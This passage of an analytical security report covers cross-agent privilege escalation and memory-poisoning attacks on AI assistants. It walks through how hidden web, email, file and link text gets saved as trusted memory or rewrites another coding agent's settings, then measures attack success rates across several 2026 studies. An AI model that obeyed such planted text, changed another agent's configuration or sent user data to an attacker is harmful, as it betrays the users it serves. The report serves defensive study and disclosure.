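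### ServiceNow's fix

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the secret, removed the record agent and told its customers. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow applied the fix to most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update.

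ServiceNow disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026 in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. The entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and credits Costello. ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added an assessment two days later that also lists no exploitation.

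The impersonation is well supported because the vendor describes it in its own entry. The entry doesn't mention the new administrator account, so the main evidence for that is Costello's demonstration. His claim that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found is harder to accept at face value, because his company sells protection for ServiceNow agents.

Costello warns that the fix addressed only one instance of a wider problem, since customers can still build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed, and a new secret can leak like the old one. He recommends requiring a second factor whenever the platform links an outside identity to an employee's account, which would have stopped his attack at the impersonation stage. He also advises companies to review agents before deployment and switch off unused ones, because an active agent can be exposed even if nobody has deployed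 it.

### Coding agents that share a folder

The term "cross-agent privilege escalation" originally described a narrower case than the ones above. According to Willison's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger coined it for cases where an attacker can trick coding agents on the same system into changing each other's settings. Rehberger introduced it in a September 2025 post, also titled *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

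Programmers often use more than one coding agent on the same project, perhaps to get a second opinion or to have one agent review another's work. Each agent has instruction files and settings files. The settings files, many of which are in the project folder, can determine which commands the agent may run without asking and which outside tools it loads.

In Rehberger's demonstration, an indirect prompt injection takes over GitHub Copilot and makes it alter the settings of Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. The next time the programmer uses Claude Code, it loads the altered settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings. The two agents never exchange a message, and some time may pass between the first agent's change and its effect on the second.

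Rehberger had previously shown that Copilot and several other agents could escape their restrictions by rewriting their own settings. Some vendors responded by making their agents ask the user before changing those settings. This doesn't protect one agent's settings from another, so Copilot can still write to Claude Code's.

The gap grows with each additional agent. Suppose every agent can write to the whole folder except its own settings. With two agents, each can change the other's settings, so two of the four combinations of agent and settings are open. With five agents, 20 of the 25 combinations are open. A vendor could also bar its agent from competitors' settings, but it would have to track where every other product stores them.

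The agent that loads the file is no better able to spot the change. Coding agents commonly run under the programmer's account, so the operating system lists the same owner for a file whichever agent wrote it. Willison concluded that he should run such tools in a locked-down container, which separates them from the rest of the computer. That would limit the damage, but two agents in one container could still alter each other's settings. Rehberger suggests isolating each agent's settings from the other agents. At the least, he wants agents to ask before writing to any hidden file or folder, where programs often keep their configuration.

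Rehberger reported the Copilot demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft's security team did not consider it severe enough to need immediate servicing, but might look into better protections. The attack requires a successful injection and a programmer who later opens the second agent, which programmers who use two agents will do in the normal course of their work. If the attack succeeds, a stranger's code runs on the programmer's computer. Rehberger shows the attack on video but gives no success rate, and he describes the products as they were in September 2025.

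Agents that share a project on a hosted platform may face a similar risk. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that a single edit permission was enough to create a rogue agent on a Google platform, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in its project.

### The sender and the cause

The check in adk-python worked as its developers intended, and the account that posted the comment was a collaborator. But the check could not establish whether a stranger had caused the comment, since the same account name appeared either way. ServiceNow's check was weaker, because an email address does not even establish who sent a message. A shared project folder may have no check on the sender, only a rule that a file in the right place counts as the user's wishes. In all three cases, the software treated the apparent source of a comment,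 message or file as permission to act on it.

Better identification would solve part of the problem, and Pillar recommends separate identities for agents. If adk-bot had been recognisable as an agent, the software could have rejected its instructions. But even exact identification would not show why an agent acted.

*Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a sample customer-service agent that Google published that year. The agent signs every change it makes to a database, which ties the change to that agent and exposes later tampering. Google also recommends giving each agent its own service account. If a customer with a $149 order persuaded the agent to refund $10,000, the signature on the refund would still be genuine, so the design relies on a separate transaction limit to block it.

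The same gap would make an investigation harder. To find the person responsible for a comment by adk-bot, an investigator would have had to check what the public agent had read just before posting it.

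## How outside text becomes a stored memory

An agent with persistent memory could have read text in an email three weeks before it acted and saved it in its own words as something its user wants. Checking what the agent read just before it acted may therefore not reveal who steered it.

Planted text has to get through four stages before it does harm. In the write stage, the assistant saves the text to memory. In the retention stage, the text or a copy of it stays there while the user does other things. In the retrieval stage, the host loads it into a later session. In the action stage, the model follows the planted instruction or relies on the false claim. The attack can fail at any stage. For example, an assistant might save a false claim about a hotel but never load it because its user only asks for help with spreadsheets.

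### The stages in symbols

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, built a benchmark that follows a planted text through these stages. They number an agent's sessions from 1 to T and describe its memory with two equations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

In the first equation, the new memory depends on the old memory and on what happened in the latest session. M_t is everything in memory after session t, and memory starts out empty. τ_t is the full record of the session, with the user's request, each action the agent took and its result, and the final answer. U is what the memory software does when it saves. Some software extracts short facts, while other software links notes together or builds a graph.

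The second equation describes how stored memory is loaded. At the start of session t, the user makes a request, x_t, and the retrieval function, ρ, selects the stored entries that suit it. The host adds the resulting text, c_t, to the request before the model starts work. Session t has access only to M_{t−1}, the memory left by earlier sessions.

In this model, the attacker can only add text, p, to the end of one tool result in one session, t₀. The attacker cannot change the user's requests, the developer's instructions, the memory software or any later result. But the altered result is part of the session record, τ_{t₀}, and U works from the whole record, so p can enter memory along with the user's own words. The function ψ(τ_t) is 1 if the agent did what the attacker wanted in session t, and 0 if it did not.

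Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely states that the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. Suppose the agent reads this email in session 1, arranges a meeting in session 2 and sends a customer an invoice in session 3.

| Stage | What happens | In the notation |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The assistant saves the forwarding rule after reading the email | M₁ contains the rule |
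| Retention | The rule is still there after the meeting | M₂ contains the rule |
| Retrieval | The request to send an invoice brings up the rule | c₃ contains the rule |
| Action | The agent also sends the invoice to the attacker | ψ(τ₃) = 1 |

If the agent forwarded an invoice during session 1, that would be ordinary indirect prompt injection, because the email was still in the context window. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude that session (t₀) when they measure lasting effects.

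Retention can also create entries beyond the original. The record of session 3 now shows the agent forwarding an invoice, and U may save this as the way the assistant handles invoices. Yang and colleagues call the survival of the original entry "persistence" and the appearance of new or rewritten entries "propagation". After propagation, deleting the original rule leaves the copy in memory.

The notation describes software that saves once, at the end of each session. Some products save during a conversation, but the later stages work the same way.

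### What makes an assistant save something

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Huawei Canada, sorts the ways text can enter an assistant's memory by what starts the write and what determines the saved wording.

| Route | What starts the write | What determines the saved words |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request |
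| Standing policy | Content the model considers worth keeping | The model's judgement |
| Summary | The end of a session or a full context window | The summarising prompt and the model |
| Learned procedure | A finished task the agent considers reusable | The agent's judgement |

An attacker using the explicit route has to include text that looks like a command, which a filter may recognise. The other routes don't need command-like text. Many assistants have a standing policy to save anything relevant or important, so a false statement that sounds useful may be enough.

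TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security firm Forcepoint. A web page about travel disruption includes a paragraph, hidden from human readers, that names a certain company as the official provider for emergency bookings and says to recommend it whenever someone urgently needs to change a trip. Without a command to save it, the assistant stores this as a fact about how the organisation handles travel. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company.

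Learned procedures are riskier than memories the agent only consults, because the agent carries them out. Some agents write up a completed task as a set of steps to reuse. If hostile text added a step to the task, that step can end up in the procedure. Dash and colleagues point out that agents that refine their own procedures may count every run without an error as evidence that the steps are sound. A step that copies a file to a stranger causes no error, so the agent would keep it.

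### ChatGPT's memory tool

In 2024, soon after OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT, Johann Rehberger tested whether outside text could make it save a memory. The model saved memories by calling a tool, and the host appended them to the system prompt, the instructions that open every new chat.

In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger describes three attempts to make ChatGPT save memories from outside content. A Google document that ChatGPT opened through a connected account made it save every item on a list. An uploaded image could also make it save memories. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything while reading a web page, but Rehberger found indirect methods that worked a few times. He concluded that no fixed rule in the software stopped the model from calling the memory tool after it had read outside text. He suspected that OpenAI was using a second model call to look for instructions, in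 which case the protection would depend on another model's judgement.

ChatGPT displayed a notice whenever it changed its memory, so an attentive user could have spotted the change. To judge whether the change was legitimate, though, the user had to open the notice and read the entry.

Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that outside text could now alter the user's stored profile and affect every later conversation. A month later he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In it, a web page planted a memory that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, and every reply, to a server he controlled, even in new chats.

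In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the Mac app by closing the path the data left through. Rehberger wrote at the time that websites and documents could still store arbitrary memories. The fix blocked one harmful action but left the write stage open.

OpenAI later restricted memory itself. SecurityWeek reports that ChatGPT normally cannot use memory in a chat that also uses Connectors, the feature that links it to mailboxes, file stores and other services. This keeps strangers' emails away from the memory tool. However, Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that a file the user shared with ChatGPT could still cause it to create, change and delete memories. Radware sells security products and was promoting a new one for AI agents. It reported its findings in September 2025 to Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI. Radware says Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within days.

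Radware's timeline lists OpenAI's fix for the vulnerability on 16 December 2025 but doesn't describe what changed. OpenAI may have stopped shared files from creating memories, or it may again have blocked only the actions a planted memory could trigger.

### Session summaries in Amazon Bedrock Agents

Rehberger's attacks had to get the model to call a tool to save a memory. An assistant that summarises every session saves the summary automatically, so the attacker only has to get their text included in it.

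*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The team built a travel assistant that could manage bookings and read websites. They switched on the memory feature, kept Amazon's default prompts, and left off Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter for harmful content. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack could affect only the person who opened the page.

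That person asked the assistant to read a guide to US national parks that contained text hidden from human readers. The assistant answered normally because Unit 42 had written the hidden text for a separate model call, which would summarise the session afterwards.

When the session ended, the software gave a model the record of the conversation and asked it to summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions. That record included the web page as the result of a tool call. The attacker controlled only the page, but Unit 42 had written it so that the model would mistake some of it for the summarising instructions. Amazon's default prompt instructed the model not to forget any detail and did not warn it about outside text. The summary described the trip planning correctly but included the attacker's instructions under an invented heading.

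A few days later, the user came back to book a flight. The host loaded the summary into the agent's system instructions, where developers put their own rules. The agent booked the flight and sent the booking details to the attacker, but the user saw only a confirmed booking. Developers can set Bedrock to keep such summaries for up to 365 days.

Unit 42 says this is not a vulnerability in Bedrock, and Amazon did not announce a change to the product. Amazon said developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on existing features, especially the Guardrails policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 repeats this advice but doesn't report rerunning the attack with Guardrails on, and it doesn't say how many attempts the original demonstration took.

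Both companies also recommend checking whether the user's input is safe before processing it. That seems less likely to help here, since the user asked a normal question with a link in it, and the hostile text arrived later, when the agent opened the page.

### Links that fill in the user's request

Many assistants accept web links that open a new chat with a request already filled in. A website can put such a link behind a button that offers to summarise an article. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were adding a second request to these links, asking the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. The assistant carries out both requests when the user clicks the button. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

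The link puts the company's words where the user's would normally go. In the ChatGPT and Bedrock cases, the software had a record that the hostile text came from a document or a web page, but here it records the text as a request from the user. The user clicked the button but probably expected only a summary. The full request is in the link's address, which few people read before clicking.

Dash and colleagues exclude this situation from their study because they assume an attacker cannot send messages as the user. It also gets around one of the protections Microsoft lists for Copilot, separating the user's instructions from outside content, because the outside content arrives as the user's instruction. Filters for known patterns have a better chance of working, as does requiring the assistant to ask before saving anything from a link.

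Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and is still adding them. In several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour, though it does not say which cases or which protection was responsible. Users can also view and delete Copilot's saved memories. The links Microsoft found also targeted ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, but its article does not cover what those companies changed.

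### How the text loses its origin

Microsoft demonstrated the technique with a fictional website about productivity. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the resulting memory. The assistant filed it under the user's interests and recorded the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. Anyone reading the entry later would reasonably assume that the user had expressed this preference, but it came from the website's claim about itself.

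Outside text becomes a stored memory gradually. The model already has trouble telling sources apart while it works, and it then rewrites the material to save it. A careful note would record that a travel website claimed to be the official provider, but a typical summary records only that the company is the official provider. The summary is shorter and easier to store, but it omits the attribution that would have made a reader suspicious.

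Dash and colleagues found that agent systems typically don't check a model's decision to save something before carrying it out, and have no robust way to track where the saved information came from. Summarising prompts also tend not to include instructions to treat trusted and untrusted sources differently. If a claim appears several times in the material, the model may treat it as more important and be more likely to keep it.

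The text then gains authority when it is loaded. Bedrock placed the summary in the system instructions, and ChatGPT added its memories to the system prompt, so a sentence from a stranger's web page came back alongside the developer's rules. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the wording makes this worse, since models judged who was speaking mainly by how a passage sounded, and an entry that states the user's preferences sounds like the user.

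In the later session, the assistant interprets the entry based on how it was saved. The invoice rule looks like the user's preference, and the claim about emergency bookings looks like the assistant's own knowledge. Dash and colleagues also describe a fabricated record of a past task, with a description, a method and a successful outcome. An agent that stores this record may repeat the method because it appears to have worked before.

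In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco calls the mixing of untrusted with trusted data "trust laundering". He says such data is very hard to trace because it blends in with the agent's normal reasoning. Habler helped disclose MemoryTrap, a since-fixed way of poisoning Claude Code's memory.

A planted memory is hard to find by reading the stored entries. If an entry says that the user likes a certain airline, the words are the same whether the user mentioned it or an advertisement did. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026) attributes the success of planted recommendations to the assistant's inability to distinguish real preferences from ones that a third party added. The user might know the difference, but only by remembering what they did and did not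 say weeks ago.

### Use outside laboratories

Microsoft's article provides the best evidence that anyone outside security research is trying this. Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, such as finance, health and legal services. The researchers also found free tools that generate such links and buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers.

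These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory, or how many later recommendations changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. A prompt would count once whether it was behind a button on a popular website or in one email that nobody opened.

The real number of attempts could be much larger, because the count covers only links sent through email and the buttons are mainly on websites. Microsoft sells tools for detecting these links, and its article explains how to use them to search for the links. But the article includes examples of the prompts, and Microsoft would gain little by inventing companies that use them.

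Every case involved a real business, and there was no sign of criminals. The aim was closer to advertising than to theft, although a hidden recommendation about health or investments could still do serious damage. Microsoft also says that others could benefit from a planted memory, because an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust the comments strangers leave there.

Some accounts make the record of real attacks look worse than it is. Dash and colleagues list Bedrock among "real-world incidents", but Unit 42 built the travel assistant, wrote the hostile page and acted as the victim. TechRadar reports that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those demonstrations show that the products were vulnerable, but not that anyone has attacked their users.

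Real attacks could also go unnoticed more easily than most break-ins. Using a stolen password often leaves a trace, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar place, while a planted memory entry looks like the user's own preference. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, who points out that the assistant may act on the entry weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. A victim who followed a bad recommendation would have no particular reason to report it as an attack.

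## How often poisoned memories last and are acted on

Six papers from 2026 measured how often text planted in an outside document enters an agent's memory and then affects its actions. Their results range from 0% to 100%, partly because the papers count different things.

The write rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant saves the planted text. The retrieval rate is the share of saved memories that the host loads into a later session, so a memory that disappears in the meantime counts as a failure here. The action rate is the share of loaded memories that the agent follows. The retrieval and action rates are conditional, because each leaves out the cases that failed earlier. An end-to-end rate covers every attempt:

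P(success) = P(written) × P(loaded | written) × P(acted on | loaded)

The vertical bar means "given that". The action rate can be 80% while the end-to-end rate is close to zero if the assistant almost never saves the text.

### Whether the assistant saves it

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models with 700 pairings of a document and a false memory about the user. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairings the false memory was about the user's preferences or how the assistant should behave, and in 200 it was about what an agent should do with its tools. The attacker could alter the document but could not see the assistant's memory, its settings or any later conversation. To find wording that worked with almost any document, the researchers had one language model write attack templates and another explain why templates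 failed. They kept the template that worked best on assistants not used in this search.

The researchers tested each model in two arrangements. In one, the model decided what to save, and in the other, a separate memory manager read the conversation and decided. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the false memory was saved.

| Model | Preferences and behaviour, model saves | Preferences and behaviour, manager saves | Agent actions, model saves | Agent actions, manager saves |
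|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted saving false memories best, and it often refused openly, while other models tended to leave the text unsaved without comment. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products, so the product around the model also matters. Claude stayed fairly resistant to the agent-action memories even in more permissive setups, so Pulipaka and colleagues suspect its safety training is responsible.

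They also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the public ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi 22 times. This confirms that the write stage works on real products. But the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so 24 out of 25 is not an estimate of how often a new attack would work on Claude. They did not run this check on Gemini.

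The document's format also makes a difference. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) describe PMPA, an attack that hides a rule in a quiz question for the agent to remember, such as adding an outsider to every new calendar event. They tested it on Claude Code and on OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. They combined 30 questions, four rules and three formats into 360 samples, which they ran with three models on each agent.

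The rule entered memory in 99.4% of trials on OpenClaw and 91.4% on Claude Code when it was plain text, and in about half when it was an image. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to treat the contents of images and PDFs as untrusted because they need a tool to read them. The averages across all formats were 73.7% for OpenClaw and 66.9% for Claude Code. All the models came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, so the Claude Code results are for Anthropic's software running other companies' models.

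Memory software can also lose some of the text. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems on 93 series of tasks and planted one text in the first task of each series. Four systems each kept at least a fragment of it in about 98% of runs or more, while the fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%. Mem0 uses a model to reduce each session to short facts, which may leave out the planted text.

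Even a successful save may not contain what the attacker wanted. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 hosted model versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The simulated user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it found. The document collection contained a false rule about sending copies of outgoing email to an outside address. GPT-5.6 Luna and two other models called the memory tool without storing the attacker's address. Claude Haiku 4.5, run through Amazon Bedrock, saved a security alert instead of the rule. A researcher who counted only calls to the memory tool would have recorded all of these as poisoned memories.

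### Whether it comes back

To test the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues started with the false memory already in the store, alongside harmless ones, so that models that rarely save such text were tested as often as the others. They then began a new session without the hostile document, and a separate model chose which memories to load. It chose the false memory 90–98% of the time when the user's request was related to it, and 3–18% of the time when the request was unrelated. Assistants that load every memory into every chat, as Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT doing, don't have this filter.

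MemoryDojo tracks the planted text for longer. The next table shows Yang and colleagues' results after they tuned the text to each memory system. Only the column for action when loaded gives a conditional rate. The columns for later tasks count every task after the one in which the agent read the text.

| Memory system | Saved, % of runs | Loaded, % of later tasks | Acted on when loaded, % | Acted on, % of later tasks | At least one action, % of runs |
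|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

Graphiti saved the planted text every time but loaded it in fewer than a third of later tasks. It keeps full records of each session, but its search returns short statements about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the record contained the planted text word for word, but the search results left it out. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, which makes it more useful to an attacker.

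Memory systems also discard or condense old material, which ought to remove some planted instructions. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at the National University of Singapore, tested how well an attack survives this. The attacker could only publish web pages. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which are older and smaller than most models in the other papers.

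Truncation drops the oldest text when the memory is full. It removed ordinary injected instructions once enough new text had arrived. The Singapore team's instruction made the agent reread the attacker's page as it worked, which kept adding a fresh copy to the recent end of the memory, and the instruction was still present in all 20 of the later rounds. The method should fail if the page goes offline, since the agent has to be able to open it.

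The memory search ranked entries by how closely they matched the current request, so the team attached the instruction to sentences about many common subjects so that some copy would resemble almost any request. The agent stored about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the search returned 50 entries, about 23 were the attacker's. But the agent had first gone through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to hostile pages, and its database held only 3,000 entries. An assistant that had read only one hostile page would not have a memory like this.

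Summarising worked much better. The agent followed the instruction in about 77% of later rounds when its memory kept the raw history, but only in about 3–15% when a model first condensed the history into reflections or lessons. Yang and colleagues say this is not a valid defence, because an instruction that survives may become a compact rule. Their injected text was also long and repetitive, so a summary would naturally shorten it. An attacker who writes text meant to survive summarising, as Unit 42 did with Bedrock, may do better.

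Copies can also build up without such a trick, through the propagation that MemoryDojo tracks. These later copies or rewrites appeared in 23% of the Letta sessions that loaded poison when the text was untuned, and in 54% when it was tuned.

### Whether the agent obeys it

When a false memory was in the context window and relevant to the request, the models tested in *Hidden in Memory* acted on it in 42–85% of conversations and 60–89% of agent tasks. They acted on it in 0–17% of cases when the request was unrelated. Another model judged whether the assistant's behaviour reflected the memory. Pulipaka and colleagues once call the 60–89% range a retrieval rate, but their results table and abstract show it is an action rate.

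Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best at the write stage, where it saved only 6.5% of the false memories about agent actions. However, it followed 60% of those that the researchers put in its memory and the host then loaded. Although this was the lowest rate of the six models, it means that Claude was protected mostly by refusing to save false memories. A hostile entry that reached its memory by another route would have a good chance of being followed.

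In the PMPA results for Claude Code, the rule entered memory in 66.9% of trials, and the attack succeeded in a later session in 81.7%. The second figure can be higher because the two have different denominators. Huang and colleagues divide successful writes by all attempts to write, but they divide leaks by the number of later-session trials, which test whether a rule already in memory takes effect. The 81.7% is therefore conditional on the rule being in memory, and it covers retrieval and action together.

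Another test in the same paper confirms this reading. Adding a protective prompt in the calendar scenario cut the write rate on OpenClaw to 0% for images and PDFs and 67% for text. Cross-session success stayed at 97%, which would be impossible if failed writes counted as trials. So on Claude Code, at most 66.9% of all hostile documents lead to a later leak.

OpenClaw shows the reverse pattern, averaging 73.7% for writing and 55.5% for later success. Across combinations of agent and model, later success ranged from 30.8% for OpenClaw with Qwen3-Max to 92.5% for Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On OpenClaw, the rule about calendar events worked 88% of the time, compared with 38% for the rule about copying emails.

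Leong's experiment suggests that caution is not the only reason an agent might store an instruction and then not follow it. Each run had four sessions. The agent read the false compliance rule in the first, did harmless work in the next two, and was supposed to review its stored policies and draft a status email in the last. Of the 29 model versions, 7 emailed the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, 11 did so less often, and 11 never did.

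GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 were in the last group, with no successful attacks in 40 runs each. They had sent almost no email to anyone, because the user had asked only for a draft, and this made them appear to be storing the rule and declining to obey it. Leong then ran 20 more trials with each model in which the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it. GPT-5.4 emailed the attacker in all 20, so its earlier zero reflected a lack of opportunity. Claude Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker in 6 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.

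A model can stop short of completing an attack in one setup, but this may not hold in another. In all 40 of Leong's main runs, the open model QwQ-32B drafted the email to the attacker but stopped before sending it. It had sent the email in an earlier screening with a longer context window.

Models also often fail to act on loaded instructions when the task gives them the chance. In MemoryDojo, agents on four of the five memory systems acted on the untuned text in about a quarter of the tasks where it was loaded, and agents on the fifth, Mem0, did so in 14%. Tuning the text raised this rate for every system. On Letta it rose from 24% to 64%, while the share of tasks in which the text was loaded rose by only about seven percentage points, so most of the attacker's gain there came from more persuasive wording.

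### From the first document to the final action

The stage rates for GPT-5.4 in *Hidden in Memory* can illustrate how the formula works. For agent tasks with a related request, they give

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83 ≈ 0.79

This figure is only an illustration. Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated end-to-end rates, which ranged from 3% to 66% across the six models for these tasks. Multiplying the average rates for each stage gives too high a figure, perhaps because the stages are not independent. For example, the false memories that are easiest to save may be harder to turn into an action, which the averages would not show. For conversations, the end-to-end rates ranged from 41% to 74%. The rate was 5% or less whenever the request was unrelated to the memory.

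In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the whole attack from start to finish. They built a simulated email assistant, and their attacker sent it a single email meant to plant an instruction. The instruction would stay inactive until the user discussed a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and then send the user's message to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker received the personal information. The table shows the results when 100 harmless sessions came between the email and the sensitive conversation.

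| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list that the model edits | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Running history in the context window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline claim of "up to 85–100%" gives the highest rate that any design reached on each of the first two models, 85% for GPT-5-mini and 100% for Gemini, so other designs may have failed less than 85% of the time. Each design had 20 test cases, four for each of five subjects, so one case changes a design's rate by five percentage points. For GPT-5, Piet and colleagues reused emails tuned to GPT-5-mini because tuning new ones would have cost too much, and they expect that GPT-5 would do worse against attacks written for it.

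Against Gemini, the success rate did not fall as the number of harmless sessions rose from 0 to 100, but it depended heavily on the order of those sessions. When the researchers shuffled them 20 times for two of the designs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for the searchable conversations and 33 for the running history. With the running history, 14 of the 20 orders gave 100% success and the other six gave much less. The experiment shows that an instruction can survive 100 sessions, but it doesn't give a dependable estimate of how often one will.

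In other experiments, ordinary use weakened planted memories. Huang and colleagues gave their agents up to five harmless tasks before the trigger and report no consistent decline. Yet success was lower after five tasks than after none in all eight combinations of agent and rule. Most of the drops were small, and a drop of 3.3 percentage points is one trial in 30. But success fell from 37% to 10% for the email rule on OpenClaw and from 87% to 50% for the form rule on Claude Code.

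The attack is harder when an agent's memory already holds other content. In another part of MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues stored about 48 past conversations in each system before the agent read the planted text, then gave the agent tasks from several areas of work, such as banking and travel. Every system retrieved the text less often than it had without the earlier conversations. On Letta, retrieval fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and the agent never acted on the text. Without the earlier conversations, agents had acted on the text more often on Letta than on any other system.

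Even a low rate per task can matter, because an attacker may need only one forwarded invoice or leaked tax return. Memora with the earlier conversations acted on the planted text in only 5% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 56 of 124 runs (45%).

### What would differ in real use

Apart from the hand-run checks on public websites, these experiments used simulated users who never looked at their assistant's memory. A real user might see a notice of a new memory and delete it. Leong's simulated users also helped the attacker by asking the agent to save whatever rules it found, which real users would not usually do. None of the rates includes the chance that someone opens the hostile document.

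The later requests also favored the attacker. Huang and colleagues wrote one request for each rule, always one that the rule could act on. In *Trojan Hippo*, the user always brought up the subject that would trigger the attack. These triggers are reasonable, since most people will eventually create a calendar event or mention money to an assistant. But the tests measure only what happens once the trigger occurs, and an attacker would have to wait for that.

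Leong's document collection held only three documents, two of them planted, and most searches in his tests of nine open models returned all three. In 1,480 of the 2,520 attack runs with those models, the agent searched the collection during one of the harmless sessions and saw the planted text again. In those runs, the attack may have lasted because the document was still there, even though the agent had also saved the rule. A company that deleted the memory but left the document in place could have the same problem.

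The attackers differed in what they knew and what they could do. Piet and colleagues' attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions, memory design and tools, and could practise on a copy. Many attackers would know less, although anyone can set up a similar assistant and experiment. The attackers in *Hidden in Memory* and PMPA could only publish or alter a document. They were in a weaker position than the attacker in MINJA, an earlier attack, who talks to the victim's agent directly.

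Attackers do far better when they can revise their text. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried an older method that disguises the false memory as a user review. In the tests on preferences and behaviour, GPT-5.4 saved the false memory 3% of the time with this method and 99.4% of the time with their own template. A vendor that tested only the older method would have concluded that the model was nearly immune. Tuned text can also work on models it wasn't tuned on. In MemoryDojo, text tuned against GPT-5.6 Luna strongly affected three other models, including ones from DeepSeek and the developer of GLM.

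Newer models are not reliably safer. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 emailed the attacker in 1 of 10 runs, while its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all 10. These samples were small, and the hosted services tested can change without notice. An earlier version of Leong's paper also reported lower attack success rates for the hosted models because of a bug in the memory tool, which the current version corrects.

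## What a credential reset changes and what it leaves in place

A planted memory can outlast a credential reset because the service keeps memories under the user's account, and the new credential gives access to the same account. The assistant can then follow the instruction in that memory using the new credential.

Yang and colleagues model memory loading as c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t), where the only inputs are the stored memory M_{t−1} and the user's request x_t. The credential only determines whose memory the host opens, so a new credential for the same account changes neither input.

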